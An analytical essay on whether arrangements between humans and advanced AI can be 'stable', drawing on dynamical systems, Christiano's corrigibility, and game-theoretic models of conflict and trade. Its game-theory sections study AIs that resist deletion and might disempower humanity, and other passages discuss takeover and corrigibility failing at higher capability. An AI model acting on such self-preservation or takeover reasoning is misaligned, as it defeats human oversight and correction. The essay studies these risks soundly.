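# Stable equilibrium and long-lived transition in arguments about governing advanced AI

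## What is being claimed about humans and advanced AI

Researchers who expect AI systems to overtake people at most kinds of work have begun to ask who would make the large decisions afterwards, on what terms, and for how long. In much of that discussion, writers call a proposed arrangement between humans and AI "stable" to recommend it or "unstable" to dismiss it. But an arrangement could leave people with a real say over their future and still be certain to end some day, and the underlying question is whether it matters if that day comes in three years or in eighty.

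People can reasonably disagree about whether an arrangement between humans and advanced AI that lasts eighty years and then ends counts as stable. One view is that it doesn't, because only the final outcome matters. The other is that eighty years is long enough to count. That is roughly the time since the first atomic bombs, most people now alive will die before it is over, and a society that can still change its mind would have many chances to do so. The disagreement is hard to see because both sides use the word "stable", but in different senses.

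### Superintelligence and alignment

Superintelligence means AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses "AGI", artificial general intelligence, for a system about as intelligent as a single human, and "ASI", artificial superintelligence, for one with superhuman abilities across virtually everything that people do or care about. A program that beats every mathematician but fails at ordinary errands lacks the breadth to qualify as superintelligent. Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, told NDTV in *Superintelligent AI Could Be A Year Away* (2026) that today's systems are "spiky", already superintelligent in many respects at mathematics but still short on common sense. He nevertheless thought that superintelligence could be a year to eighteen months away.

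Others use "superintelligence" more freely. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in a post that "Superintelligence is arriving." Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence* reported the post and noted that superintelligence remains hypothetical, with no agreed threshold for its arrival. Tom's Guide's *A few tech leaders are rebranding AI as 'superintelligence'* objected to the new label as inaccurate. The strict sense is the useful one for questions about who governs whom, because the difficulty, whatever anyone calls the system, comes from an AI that outperforms people at planning, persuading and negotiating.

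Alignment research tries to make AI systems follow the goals and limits that their developers intend. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, discussed the limits of this work in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast on AI risk. He argued that even if each system faithfully served some person or group, civilisation as a whole might still head for an outcome that no one wants. He compared this to world wars, where everyone can see one brewing and the efforts to prevent it become part of the problem. He also doubted that governments would let citizens have fully aligned assistants, since such an assistant would help its owner organise against the government.

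Duvenaud did not claim that this outcome is certain. He called good advice from aligned AI the biggest reason for hope, and said it is not at all clear which force would win in the long run. But if he is even partly right, a problem remains after people solve alignment and fend off catastrophic misuse. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* calls that work Phase 1 and the remaining problem "Phase 2". In Phase 2, people need an "equilibrium" in which they keep effective control even as AI becomes more capable than them by an ever wider margin. The alternative the essay gives is to accept the loss of control and plan for it. It doesn't discuss, at least under that heading, whether something short of an equilibrium might be enough.

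### Who decides

If humans and advanced AI coexist and interact, three broad arrangements are possible: humans keep control, AI systems run things on their own, or the two share control.

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, sketched a version of human control in a talk titled *Keeping Humans in the Loop*. Developers would build capable systems with a limit on their autonomy, which he called a leash. Before any consequential action, such as making a large payment or firing an employee, the system would have to ask a human for approval. The human would have to understand the reasons, drawbacks and benefits rather than just click "OK", so the system might need to teach the background first and even give a short quiz. Schulman presented the idea as deeply flawed. There would be a lot of pressure to drop the leash because it slows everything down, and he worried even more that regulators, once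 involved, would use it to stop AI from doing useful work. Another way to keep humans in control is to cap capability itself. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that, in November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wanted the laboratories to agree on limits to how smart superintelligence gets, with safeguards in place before each increase.

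Some people fear the opposite arrangement, in which AI systems run things on their own, but others advocate it. An essay in Forethought's newsletter argues that humans should hand decisions to philosophically reflective AIs because these AIs would be more likely than humans to answer important moral questions correctly and less likely to commit a moral catastrophe.

The line between human control and AI control is hard to draw. In *Types of Handoff to AIs*, Kokotajlo (2026), who leads a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, distinguishes handing over trust from handing over decisions. People hand over trust when AI systems could take over if they chose to, and people rely on them not to. People hand over decisions when the systems make them in practice, even if a human still signs off. Kokotajlo compares the second case to a child king with a Grand Vizier. The king's word is law,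 but anyone who wants to predict whether the kingdom will go to war should study the Vizier. By that test, a government could keep all its current formal powers and approve each proposal from its AI systems, yet have no meaningful control.

Shared control lies between these. Neither humans nor AI systems alone make the consequential decisions, and each side depends on the other. *Why humans and AI must co-evolve into a single organism* holds that a deep partnership is "the only structurally stable attractor" for futures that include humans, provided that people strongly want to keep their agency and that AI is already deeply integrated into their institutions. In the gradual disempowerment argument, Duvenaud and his co-authors see a substantial risk that humans eventually lose their share of control, because competition favours machines over them in one function after another. Both claims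 are about stability, but they may not be about the same property.

A reply to Kokotajlo's essay makes the middle ground seem more familiar. The critic observed that if all the employees of companies and governments acted together, they could expropriate the shareholders tomorrow. This puts shareholders in a somewhat risky position, yet hardly anyone would say that they have "handed over trust" to the working class, and incentives run strongly against wrecking the firm. Kokotajlo answered that he liked the analogy and that it left him somewhat dissatisfied with his own terms. The analogy is limited because human workers can't copy themselves or coordinate at machine speed, but it does show that one party can be at another's mercy, in principle, for a very long time without the other using that power.

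The threefold division is also too simple, because "humans" and "AI" are not two unified players. Control might pass back and forth among coalitions that each include both humans and AIs. Shared control might then last a century even if no particular arrangement for sharing it lasted ten years.

### What the workshops asked for

A series of workshops shows how researchers came to frame the subject as a search for stable states. The first took place on 14 July 2025. Schaeffer (2025), who attended, names David Duvenaud, Nora Ammann, Raymond Douglas and Jan Kulveit as its organisers in his notes, *Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria Workshop at ICML 2025*. The questions in the call for participants, *Upcoming workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria*, included what roles humans could play after AGI, "which positive equilibria are stable, if any", and whether future civilisations have several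 different "basins of attraction". In the mathematics of changing systems, a basin of attraction is the set of starting points that lead to the same end.

The second meeting, in San Diego on 3 December 2025, no longer had "equilibria" in its title. Its announcement, *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Economics, Culture, and Governance*, listed talks on the economics of transformative AI and on when competition leads to recognisable values. The word returned in the title of the third meeting, in Berkeley on 23 and 24 May 2026. The questions in its announcement, *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria*, included "What good stable states might we hope to reach" and whether there are equilibria that preserve human values which do not help anyone compete.

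A request for good stable states, taken literally, leaves out a good arrangement that would last forty years and then end. The organisers probably did not mean to exclude temporary arrangements. David Krueger's talk in Berkeley was on the mechanics of pausing AGI, and a pause usually ends. Still, the way a field phrases its question affects which ideas people propose.

At the first workshop, Joe Carlsmith asked whether cooperative values can survive against agents that use every resource to replicate. Morgan MacInnes, presenting joint work with Allan Dafoe, argued that technological competition sometimes pushes states to treat their own citizens worse. Liam Patell replied with a game-theoretic model. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop*, he argued that equilibria that preserve citizens' welfare can emerge under certain conditions, such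 as when only two states compete. This answers MacInnes, but only where such conditions hold, and whether a two-state competition would last five years or two hundred is a separate question.

Duvenaud thought nobody had yet proposed "any especially plausible trajectory in which human interests are respected post-AGI". The best plan he could see was to ask AI what to do and hope that property rights hold. He had hoped the event would show people that there was basically no plan, but he feared it would make experts look as if they had the situation under control.

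This is one organiser's judgement after a single day on which most speakers had between five and eight minutes, and Duvenaud himself wished he had pressed them for more precise hypotheses. It is not enough to conclude that no good arrangement exists. But it applies to long, tolerable transitions as well as to equilibria, because Duvenaud's word was "trajectory" and he hadn't heard a plausible one of either kind.

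After the second workshop, Douglas reported that there were still no good answers, but that agreement was beginning to form on useful ways to attack the problem. He also wrote that whether an outcome is truly stable "depends not just on economics and shape of future ..." but also on how human ideologies develop and on the physics of interplanetary civilisations.

If true stability requires this, no one can certify that any arrangement, good or bad, has it. Someone who accepts only certified equilibria will have to reject every proposal, including doing nothing. Claims about the next thirty years are also hard to establish, but they don't depend on the physics of interplanetary civilisations.

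### Three questions inside one word

In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Duvenaud uses "stable" and "unstable" in three senses without distinguishing them. He said that if citizens live on state payments, they will campaign constantly for a larger share, and politics will become more "unstable", meaning that policy will swing with whichever campaign is winning that week. A moment later he called this an "unstable situation" that will eventually end with people unable to control the levers of power, which means that the system itself will not last. Policy swings might bring about the end of the system, but that needs an argument, since plenty of political systems have had such swings for generations. He also said that it is probably not a "stable situation" for a government to let AI organise effectively against it, meaning that somebody powerful has a motive to stop it.

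At least three questions hide in this usage, and each deserves its own answer.

**Would the arrangement restore itself after a disturbance?** Under Schulman's leash, one large company might quietly let its systems skip the approvals, making it faster and cheaper. The arrangement would recover if customers, courts or rivals then forced the company to bring the approvals back. But if rivals copied the company, a single defection would have been enough to start undoing the arrangement. People who say that human control is unstable usually have this copying in mind.

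An arrangement that cannot recover from a disturbance may still last a long time, because the disturbance may be rare or the slide that follows may be slow. Even if the leash would not survive a defection, how long it lasts depends partly on how many companies can remove it and how easily. Perhaps few can, because the limit sits inside the trained model, as Schulman proposed, and only a handful of firms can train such models. Or perhaps every company can remove it in an afternoon, in which case it would last only until one of them had poor quarterly results.

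**Could people change it while it lasts?** A long transition is worth little if nobody can use the time to change course. In *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo's group, the point of no return in the darker of the two endings comes around September 2027. For several months afterwards, chief executives and politicians keep arguing and issuing orders, and the AI systems keep obeying. Humans appear to be in charge, but nothing they do in those months matters, because they don't know there is anything to correct. If the same situation lasted decades, they would be no better off strategically, though they would have lived through those decades.

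Humans might also be able to change course after AI systems have taken over decision-making, an arrangement most writers treat as final. In *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff*, Cleo Nardo suggests that the AI systems might hand decision-making back, and thinks this likely enough that people should not dismantle human decision-making institutions in the meantime. This assumes that the AI systems would be willing to do so, which is a large assumption.

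Some writers want an arrangement to be short-lived in order to protect the power to change it. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* recommends making new global governance arrangements "explicitly temporary" and delaying decisions about who governs space, so that civilisation is not forced early onto one path. The reverse case is a dictatorship that uses AI to watch everyone and puts down each revolt. It recovers from every disturbance and might last for centuries, and its subjects could do nothing about it. Such a regime would pass the first two tests better than any democracy, which is a problem for anyone who wants to use "stable" as praise.

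Whether three years differ from eighty therefore depends on the question. If the question is only whether the arrangement restores itself, both have failed and the difference is a detail. If it is how people live in the meantime, seventy-seven extra years are an enormous good even if the ending is the same. If it is whether people have a chance to fix mistakes, the number of years matters only together with what people can notice and do in them, so three years with working institutions could be better than eighty under the Vizier. Proposals to slow AI down, including *AI 2040: Plan A* from Kokotajlo's group, rest on this last kind of reasoning. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), introducing an interview with Kokotajlo, say the plan involves an agreement between the United States and China to slow AI development. The objection that such an agreement would eventually break down concerns only the first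 question, while the case for the agreement depends on the other two.

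## What "equilibrium", "stable" and "attractor" mean in dynamical systems

Writers on AI borrowed "equilibrium", "attractor" and "basin of attraction" from the mathematics of dynamical systems, where the words have exact meanings. A dynamical system is anything that changes over time according to a rule, such as a swinging pendulum, a cooling drink or a fish population. The exact meanings are useful even without equations, because they show how much someone claims by calling an arrangement an attractor.

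### The definitions

The state of a system is what someone would need to know about it now to predict what it does next. For a pendulum, this is its angle and speed. The angle alone is not enough, because a pendulum hanging straight down could be at rest or in mid-swing. The state space is the set of all possible states, which for the pendulum is every combination of angle and speed.

A fixed point, or equilibrium, is a state that doesn't change if nothing disturbs it. A pencil lying in a tray is at equilibrium, and so is a pencil balanced perfectly on its tip, even though a slight draught would topple it. Calling an arrangement an equilibrium therefore doesn't imply that it would survive a small disturbance.

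A fixed point is Lyapunov stable if a system that starts near it stays near it. More exactly, for any distance, however small, there is a region around the fixed point such that a system starting in that region never moves further than that distance from the fixed point. For example, if you push a book one centimetre across a table, it stays a centimetre from where it started and doesn't return. A fixed point is asymptotically stable if the system also returns to it, as a marble returns to the bottom of a bowl. People who call a political arrangement a stable equilibrium nearly always mean that it would return after a disturbance, so "stable equilibrium" should mean asymptotic stability unless someone says otherwise.

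An attractor is a state, or set of states, towards which the system moves from every starting point in some surrounding region. Room temperature is an attractor for a cup of coffee. An attractor can also be a loop of states, like the regular swing that a pendulum clock settles into. Each attractor has a basin of attraction, which is the set of starting points that lead to it. For example, raindrops that land a metre apart on opposite sides of a watershed end up in different seas.

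Structural stability is a property of the rule, not of any one state. A system is structurally stable if a small change in its equations preserves its overall pattern of behaviour, with the same number and kinds of attractors in roughly the same places. For example, a marble in a slightly dented bowl still settles near the bottom. A frictionless pendulum is not structurally stable, because it swings for ever but the slightest friction would bring it to rest.

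Milnor (1985), in *On the Concept of Attractor*, compared several definitions of an attractor, found no agreement on which was the most useful, and proposed his own. Roughly, a set of states is an attractor if a randomly chosen starting point has some chance above zero of ending up there, and if no part of the set can be removed without changing that chance. This definition doesn't require stability, and it is so broad that every smooth system on a closed and bounded space has at least one attractor. Saying that civilisation has an attractor in Milnor's sense therefore tells us very little about it.

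Milnor also gave examples in which stability and attraction do not occur together. In one, a fixed point is at the centre of infinitely many nested circles. Points on the circles never move, and points between them drift slightly outwards. Nothing that starts inside a circle can cross it, so the centre is Lyapunov stable, but it attracts no other points.

The opposite example is a point that moves round a circular track, always in the same direction, and slows to a halt at one spot. Every starting position leads to that spot, which makes it an attractor in Milnor's sense. But a point that starts slightly past it must go all the way round before it comes back. If shared control between humans and AI were an attractor of this sort, a small disturbance might send society through a century of dictatorship before shared control returned. The claim that society always returns to shared control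 would then be true but not very reassuring. It would also assume that nothing irreversible, such as human extinction, happens on the way.

### A model with made-up numbers

A model with one variable shows how the definitions work together. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are not estimates of anything. Let x be the share of consequential decisions that humans make, so that x = 1 means humans decide everything and x = 0 means AI systems do. Suppose that x changes according to the rule

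dx/dt = x(1 − x)(x − a), with a = 0.4.

The left side is the rate at which the human share changes, and is positive when the share is rising. The equation describes a case in which people who make more than 40% of the decisions can write the rules and use that power to win back more. Below 40%, each decision they hand over makes the next one easier to hand over. The factors x and 1 − x make the rate zero once one side makes all the decisions.

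The fixed points, or equilibria, are the values of x at which the speed is zero. A product is zero only when one of its factors is, so they are x = 0, x = 0.4 and x = 1. We can find out which are stable by moving x slightly away from each and seeing which way it goes. At x = 0.41 the speed is 0.41 × 0.59 × 0.01, or about +0.0024, so the human share keeps rising, away from 0.4. At x = 0.39 the speed is about −0.0024, so the share keeps falling.

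The slope of the speed at a fixed point gives the same answer without trial values. Call the speed f(x). Very close to a fixed point, a small deviation grows or shrinks at a rate equal to the slope f′(x) there, so a negative slope means that the deviation dies away. Here

f′(x) = −3x² + 2(1 + a)x − a.

This equals −0.4 at x = 0, −0.6 at x = 1 and +0.24 at x = 0.4. The points x = 0 and x = 1 are therefore stable equilibria and attractors, and x = 0.4 is an unstable equilibrium. Every starting point below 0.4 is in the basin of x = 0, and every one above it is in the basin of x = 1. A society at exactly 0.4 stays there until a disturbance, however small, moves it away. These results don't establish how long a society that starts near 0.4 would stay near it.

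*Attraction and Repulsion*, a chapter of mathematical lecture notes, has almost the same example, but with time moving in steps. Each step replaces x with x²(3 − 2x), so x changes by 2x(1 − x)(x − 0.5). Every starting point between 0 and 1 except 0.5 goes to either 0 or 1. The whole interval from 0 to 1 also counts as an attracting set, because points just outside it move towards it.

That last fact matters for arguments about AI. "Humans end up with somewhere between none and all of the decisions" describes an attracting set, but it could never be false. If someone defines "partnership" so loosely that it covers both a 2% and a 98% human share of decisions, showing that partnership is an attractor is easy but uninformative.

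The model is structurally stable. If a is 0.45 instead of 0.4, there are still two attractors at the ends with an unstable equilibrium between them. But this does not protect a society near the boundary. Suppose that AI systems become more capable and a rises to 0.7, because people now need to hold 70% of the decisions to keep the rules in their favour. A society at x = 0.6 was moving towards full human control and would now move towards none. Nothing disturbed x, and the model still has the same arrangement of equilibria, but the boundary is now above 0.6. An equilibrium is defined for fixed conditions, so anyone who applies the concept to AI has to say what happens as capability grows.

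### Adding a law that pushes back

Now suppose that a legislature passes a law that pushes the human share back towards 0.4, and pushes harder the further the share has strayed. This adds a term −k(x − 0.4), where k is the strength of the law. The equation becomes

dx/dt = (x − 0.4)(x(1 − x) − k).

The slope at the middle is now 0.24 − k, so the middle is a stable equilibrium if k is greater than 0.24, that is, if the law pulls the share back faster than competition drives it away. A weaker law still changes the other fixed points, which are the values at which x(1 − x) = k.

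| Strength of the law, k | Fixed points | Where the human share ends up |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0.4, 1 | 0 from below 0.4; 1 from above |
| 0.10 | 0.11, 0.4, 0.89 | 0.11 from below 0.4; 0.89 from above |
| 0.23 | 0.36, 0.4, 0.64 | 0.36 from below 0.4; 0.64 from above |
| 0.245 | 0.4, 0.43, 0.57 | 0.4 from below 0.43; 0.57 from above |
| 0.30 | 0.4 | 0.4 from everywhere |

Shared control can be stable even when one particular division of decisions is not. In the row for k = 0.23, the law is too weak to make the middle stable, so a critic could correctly call a 40% human share an unstable equilibrium. But the share then settles at either 36% or 64%, and most people would describe both as shared control.

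At k = 0.245 the middle is stable, but its basin ends at 0.43, and a society pushed above that point settles at 0.57 instead. The middle attracts every starting point only when k exceeds 0.25. The gap between 0.24 and 0.25 is tiny and comes from the numbers chosen, but in general, recovering from small disturbances is a weaker property than recovering from all of them.

This law has an unrealistic feature. It still pushes back when x = 0, although by then nobody would be left in a position to enforce it. Suppose instead that enforcement depends on people, so that the push shrinks as the human share shrinks. Replacing the law's term with −kx(x − 0.4) gives

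dx/dt = x(x − 0.4)(1 − x − k).

The middle equilibrium is now stable if k is greater than 0.6, but x = 0 remains an attractor for any k below 1. With k = 0.8, the human share recovers from any fall that stops above 0.2, but below 0.2 it declines to zero. Shared control is then a stable equilibrium in the full technical sense, yet a single large enough shock still ends it permanently. It therefore matters a great deal who enforces the law and whether they could still enforce it when needed.

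### Calling an outcome an attractor

In discussions of AI, people sometimes call an outcome an attractor when they mean that it is likely, but an attractor can be unlikely. In the original model, x = 1 is an attractor, but a society that starts at 0.3 has no chance of reaching it without a push. Milnor's definition requires only that a randomly chosen starting point have some chance above zero of leading to the attractor, and the world's starting point isn't randomly chosen. An outcome can also be likely without being an attractor. For example, a recession is likely at some time in the next thirty years, though no economy settles into permanent recession. To infer that an attractor is likely, a writer has to show that the world is already inside its basin and that shocks are too small to push it out.

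Others use "attractor" as a recommendation, but like "stable", the term doesn't mean that a state is desirable. Complete AI control and complete human control are both attractors in the model, so anyone who recommends one needs a separate argument about how people would live in it.

Calling an arrangement the only attractor is a much stronger claim than either of these, because it rules out every other destination, including ones nobody has thought of. The essay that describes partnership between humans and AI as the "only structurally stable attractor" makes this claim, but only for futures that include people. It compares five arrangements, in which AI is an adversary in conflict with people, a slave under their command, an isolated mind that advises but can't act, a god that runs everything, or a partner that depends on people as they depend on it.

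According to the essay, every arrangement except partnership breaks down. Conflict lasts only until one side wins. Companies that let their AI systems plan for themselves outcompete companies that keep theirs under orders, and the same competitive pressure leads to the release of isolated systems. If an AI rules as a god, people lose their bargaining power, and in the long run nothing prevents the AI from discarding them.

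However, the argument about the god shows that the arrangement is terrible for people, not that it is unstable. The essay's author concedes that it can be stable from the AI's side, which makes it an attractor like x = 0 in the model. Limiting the claim to futures that include people is legitimate, but it changes what "only" means. A system that starts close enough to the excluded attractor will still move toward it.

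The reasoning by elimination also has a gap, because the fifth arrangement might be unstable even if the other four are. An attractor can be a cycle, and the essay describes one. A slave regime can break down into conflict, and conflict can end with people suppressing the AI and making it a slave again. A society could repeat this cycle for a long time without reaching partnership. To rule this out, the author would need to show that each pass through the cycle has a real chance of ending it, and that partnership rather than the god arrangement would follow.

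The positive case rests on an analogy and some design proposals. Mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy, descend from free-living bacteria, and now neither they nor the cell can survive without the other. For AI, the author suggests that moving money or launching weapons should require cryptographic approval from several human-supervised systems running different code. The author also suggests that training should be impossible to complete without regular feedback from many kinds of people, who would hold a veto. These measures correspond to k. As with Schulman's leash, they make partnership an attractor only if the push back against a company that skips an approval is larger than the company's gain from skipping it, and the essay doesn't estimate either.

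The author answers that AI systems which override people will provoke political and economic resistance. That may well be right while people have the means to resist. But such resistance works like the law that people must enforce themselves, which protected the middle and left x = 0 an attractor. The pressure that the author uses against the slave regime also doesn't obviously stop under a partnership, since a company whose AI needed slightly less human feedback than its rivals' would still have an advantage.

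"Structurally stable" adds less than it seems to. Milnor calls an attractor robust if every sufficiently small change in the rule leaves an attractor close to the old one, and he notes that any asymptotically stable periodic orbit is robust. A fixed point is the simplest such orbit, so if partnership were a stable equilibrium, it would already be robust against small changes. The essay also claims stability as AI grows from roughly human ability to far beyond it, which is not a small change. To support that claim, someone would have to show that the restoring forces remain strong enough at every level of capability. The author describes the essay as conceptual, says it contains no formal model and lists building one as future work. That is a fair description of the argument, which makes partnership a proposal worth modelling but does not yet justify the word "only".

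### Christiano's broad basin

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano made better-supported use of the vocabulary in *Corrigibility* (2017), where he argued that AI developers don't need to hit a narrow target. He called an AI "corrigible" if it helps its overseers find and correct its mistakes, stay informed about what it is doing and remain in effective control. He claimed that a sufficiently corrigible AI tends to become more corrigible over time, so that corrigibility "marks out a broad basin of attraction towards acceptable outcomes."

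Christiano described a force that pulls the system back, which most people who use the phrase do not. An ordinary agent prefers to build successors that share its own preferences, so if it has a distorted version of what its overseer wants, the distortion persists or gets worse. A corrigible agent prefers to build successors that share the overseer's preferences. Even if it knows them only approximately, it knows that the overseer would like the approximation to improve, so errors shrink from one generation of AI to the next. He compared this to walking along the bottom of a ravine instead of a balance beam.

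The pull depends on why the AI accepts correction. Christiano thought that if it does so only because this serves its long-term goals, and those goals differ slightly from the overseer's, the two would become adversaries and the AI would stop being corrigible. He placed his hopes in AI that acts on the overseer's short-term wishes, including the wish that it switch off when told. He argued that these wishes should be easy to predict, and that a smarter AI should predict them better.

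A lineage of AI systems can correct errors in every generation and still leave the basin of attraction. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each generation removes half the error it inherited and adds a new error of size 1, always in the same direction. The total error then approaches 2. If each generation removes only a tenth, the total approaches 10. In a basin that extends 5 units from the centre, the first lineage stays inside and the second is out after seven generations. To establish Christiano's claim, someone would need to know how strongly each generation corrects errors, how large the new errors are and how far away the edge of the basin is. Nobody can locate the edge without a definition of corrigibility, and Christiano put the chance that there is a clean concept people could state in advance at perhaps 50–50.

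How broad a basin is also depends on direction. Christiano granted that some small changes to an AI's mind would undoubtedly send it off course, and that the task was to build AI so that its likely successors stay where the landscape resembles a ravine. He called his account "not at all formal" and accepted that an AI which learns corrigibility from training could fail in situations unlike its training. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longstanding pessimist about alignment, worried that an AI might seem corrigible while it was less capable than people, then behave in extreme ways when it reconsidered the same principle at a higher level of intelligence. In the model's terms, the worry is that a moves. Christiano replied that corrigibility would shape how the AI reasons, rather than being a principle it re-examined. His reply is a reason for hope about AI built in one particular way, and it would need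 testing at each new level of capability.

Later writers have questioned how far the basin extends. *The limits of corrigibility* argues that, outside a few simple examples, strong corrigibility requires working out what humans value, and that this matters more as the AI's decisions become more powerful and longer-term. If so, the basin is narrowest for the decisions where people most need it to be wide. *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* (2022) contrasts Christiano's approach with ambitious value learning, in which an AI tries to learn human values outright, and asks whether those values might also have a broad basin.

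*Corrigibility Transformation* starts from a difficulty for both ideas, which is that many partly learned goals give an AI a reason to resist further changes to its goals. An AI partway to the right goal may therefore move away from it, even if it is already close. The paper proposes a procedure that turns nearly any goal into a version that accepts changes through designated channels, reportedly without a loss of performance. This would supply part of the restoring force by design. It would not by itself establish Christiano's further claim that an AI will actively try to make its successors better, because an AI can accept corrections without seeking them out.

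Even if such a basin were proven to exist, it would describe an AI and its overseer, whereas the variable x described a whole society. Overseers could each ask a faithful AI to make one more decision for them, and the human share of decisions would fall even though every AI stayed at the bottom of its basin. An AI that is corrigible in Christiano's broad sense might warn them, because it is supposed to help people remain in effective control. The overseers would still have to heed the warning and accept being slower than competitors who ignored it.

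## What "stable" means in game theory, institutions and deterrence

In the dynamical models, the human share of decisions rises or falls according to a rule, without anyone making choices. Much of the writing on AI governance starts instead from what companies, governments and AI systems would choose. Its idea of stability comes from game theory, the study of institutions or nuclear strategy, and "stable" means something different in each.

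### Nash equilibrium

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each player, in which no player could do better by changing only their own choice. Driving on the left is an example in Britain, because anyone who switched alone would risk a crash. The definition takes the players, their options and their pay-offs as given, and assumes that everyone else's choices stay the same. It does not cover what people would do after somebody made a mistake.

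*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) applies the concept to AIs whose goals differ from people's and that could win or lose a fight with humanity. Under present law, the company that built such an AI owns it. The company has good reason to delete it and run a more obedient one, and the AI has good reason to resist, since it can't pursue its goals after deletion. Because the police and the government would back the company, the AI also has a reason to disable people in general.

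In the model, each side can either attack, which means trying to permanently disempower the other, or ignore the other and pursue its own goals. The first number in each cell is the AIs' payoff and the second is the humans'.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore AIs |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| AIs ignore humans | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

In Salib and Goldstein's game, if humans attack, the AIs get 1,000 by attacking too and nothing by ignoring them. If humans ignore the AIs, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring humans. Whatever humans do, the AIs do better by attacking, and the same is true for humans. Mutual attack is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, although it gives each side a third of what peace would. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Salib and Goldstein invented the numbers and say that only their order matters. They accept that other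 games might describe the situation better, and chose this one partly because it is the hardest to escape.

The equilibrium here is the pair of decisions that leads to war. That war might be over within hours and would probably eliminate one side, so a Nash equilibrium need not produce a lasting arrangement.

### Rights that change the game

Threatening AIs with punishment wouldn't help much, because an AI that already expects deletion has little left to lose. Salib and Goldstein next consider a right not to be deleted. Under this right, humans could still exploit the AIs by putting them to work, and if an AI obeyed, it would get 1,500 and humans would get 3,500. The AI would get only 1,000 by fighting, and humans would get only 3,000 by leaving the AIs alone, so exploitation and obedience are a Nash equilibrium.

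The equilibrium is fragile. The AIs need more than 1,000 to obey and humans need more than 3,000 to keep exploiting them, so there must be more than 4,000 to divide. The original game has 5,000. If an unopposed attack were worth 3,999 instead, the game would still be a prisoner's dilemma, but no division would satisfy both sides. The equilibrium is also perverse, because kinder humans would be less safe. If they stopped exploiting the AIs, an unopposed attack would be worth 5,000 to the AIs.

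Salib and Goldstein therefore propose that AIs should be able to make contracts, hold property and sue for damages, as corporations can. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time. Each trade is worth only 3 to each side, but the two can keep trading. An attack would end trade for good. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained more than the 5,000 it could have seized.

| | Humans attack | Humans trade |
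|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| AIs trade | 0 / 5,000 | over 5,000 / over 5,000 |

Mutual trade is now a Nash equilibrium, but so is mutual attack, because an AI that expects an attack still does better by attacking. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge this and call the game a stag hunt, in which each side wants to cooperate if the other will. The rights make peace possible without ruling out war, and the outcome depends on what each side expects. This is one of their reasons for granting the rights early, while AIs are still too weak to demand them. Humans would have to give something up to do so, which would show that they meant to cooperate.

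The more trade is worth, the more suspicion this peace could survive. Suppose trade is worth 6,000 in total and each side attacks with a probability of 50%. Attacking and trading are then both worth 3,000 on average, so neither side gains by switching, and this too is a Nash equilibrium. But it is unstable, like the pencil balanced on its tip. If the chance of an attack rises to 51%, attacking becomes slightly better, and as each side becomes more likely to attack, the other has more reason to attack too. If trade is worth only 5,001, a one-in-a-thousand chance of attack makes attacking the better choice. If it is worth 10,000, the chance has to exceed 83%. Salib and Goldstein expect the gains from trade to be far larger than the gains from conflict, which would make the peace robust.

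That depends on trade continuing for long enough. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting (valuing later gains less than earlier ones) and say that including it would generally just require more rounds. But with their numbers, if each trade counts for 0.1% less than the one before, an endless series of trades is worth only 3,000, and no number of rounds makes up the difference. A 0.1% chance in each round that trade stops for good has the same effect. The numbers are schematic, so they can't be used to estimate how patient real AIs would need to be, but an impatient AI, or one that expected to outgrow its human customers soon, might prefer to attack.

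It also matters whether the two sides know when trade will end. Salib and Goldstein note that the peaceful equilibrium requires that the number of rounds not be fixed in advance. If both sides knew which trade would be the last, each would rather attack than make it. Each would foresee this and attack one trade earlier, and so on back to the start. Humans and AIs who were certain that trade would stop benefiting them on 1 January 2060 might therefore fight tomorrow. This supports the claim that an arrangement that is bound to end will break down early, but only where both sides know the end date.

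Salib and Goldstein argue that trade could remain worthwhile for a long time, even with AIs that are better than people at everything. Such an AI might hire people to maintain its servers because it has more valuable uses for its own computing power. They concede that a powerful enough AI would gain nothing from trade. AIs might reach that point sooner than the comparison with human economies suggests, because an AI can copy itself to do maintenance and similar work once hardware is cheap enough.

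Even if peace remained an equilibrium throughout, its terms could get much worse for people. In another of their examples, a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side would have an even chance of winning. War is worth 40% of the total to each side, so each side prefers any peace that gives it more. If the AIs' chance of winning rose to 90%, war would be worth 72% to them and 8% to humans. Both sides would still prefer some peace to war, but the AIs could insist on at least 72%, leaving humans with at most 28%.

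### Institutions that undermine themselves

A Nash equilibrium is defined for one game with fixed pay-offs, but decades of trade would change the pay-offs. Greif and Laitin (2004), in *A Theory of Endogenous Institutional Change*, studied how this happens in human institutions. They define an institution as a system of rules, beliefs, norms and organisations that produces regular behaviour. It is self-enforcing if each person does best by following it, given what they expect others to do.

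Greif and Laitin argue that an institution can end without a shock from outside, even if nobody currently has a reason to deviate, because it can slowly change the conditions it depends on, such as people's wealth or loyalties. They call these conditions quasi-parameters. People treat them as fixed when deciding what to do this year, but they change over decades. An institution reinforces itself if the changes it causes make it self-enforcing in a wider range of circumstances, and undermines itself if they narrow that range.

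Medieval Genoa is their example of an institution that undermined itself. From about 1096, its main clans governed the city together, and each refrained from seizing power because the others were armed. Their cooperation made Genoa rich, and so more worth seizing. The clans fortified their neighbourhoods, built networks of supporters and raised their members to avenge insults. From 1154 the Emperor Frederick Barbarossa threatened the city, and the clans held together against him. When wars in Germany drew him away in 1164, Genoa fell into civil war. His absence can't be the whole explanation, because the city had been at peace before 1154 without any such threat, when there was less wealth to seize.

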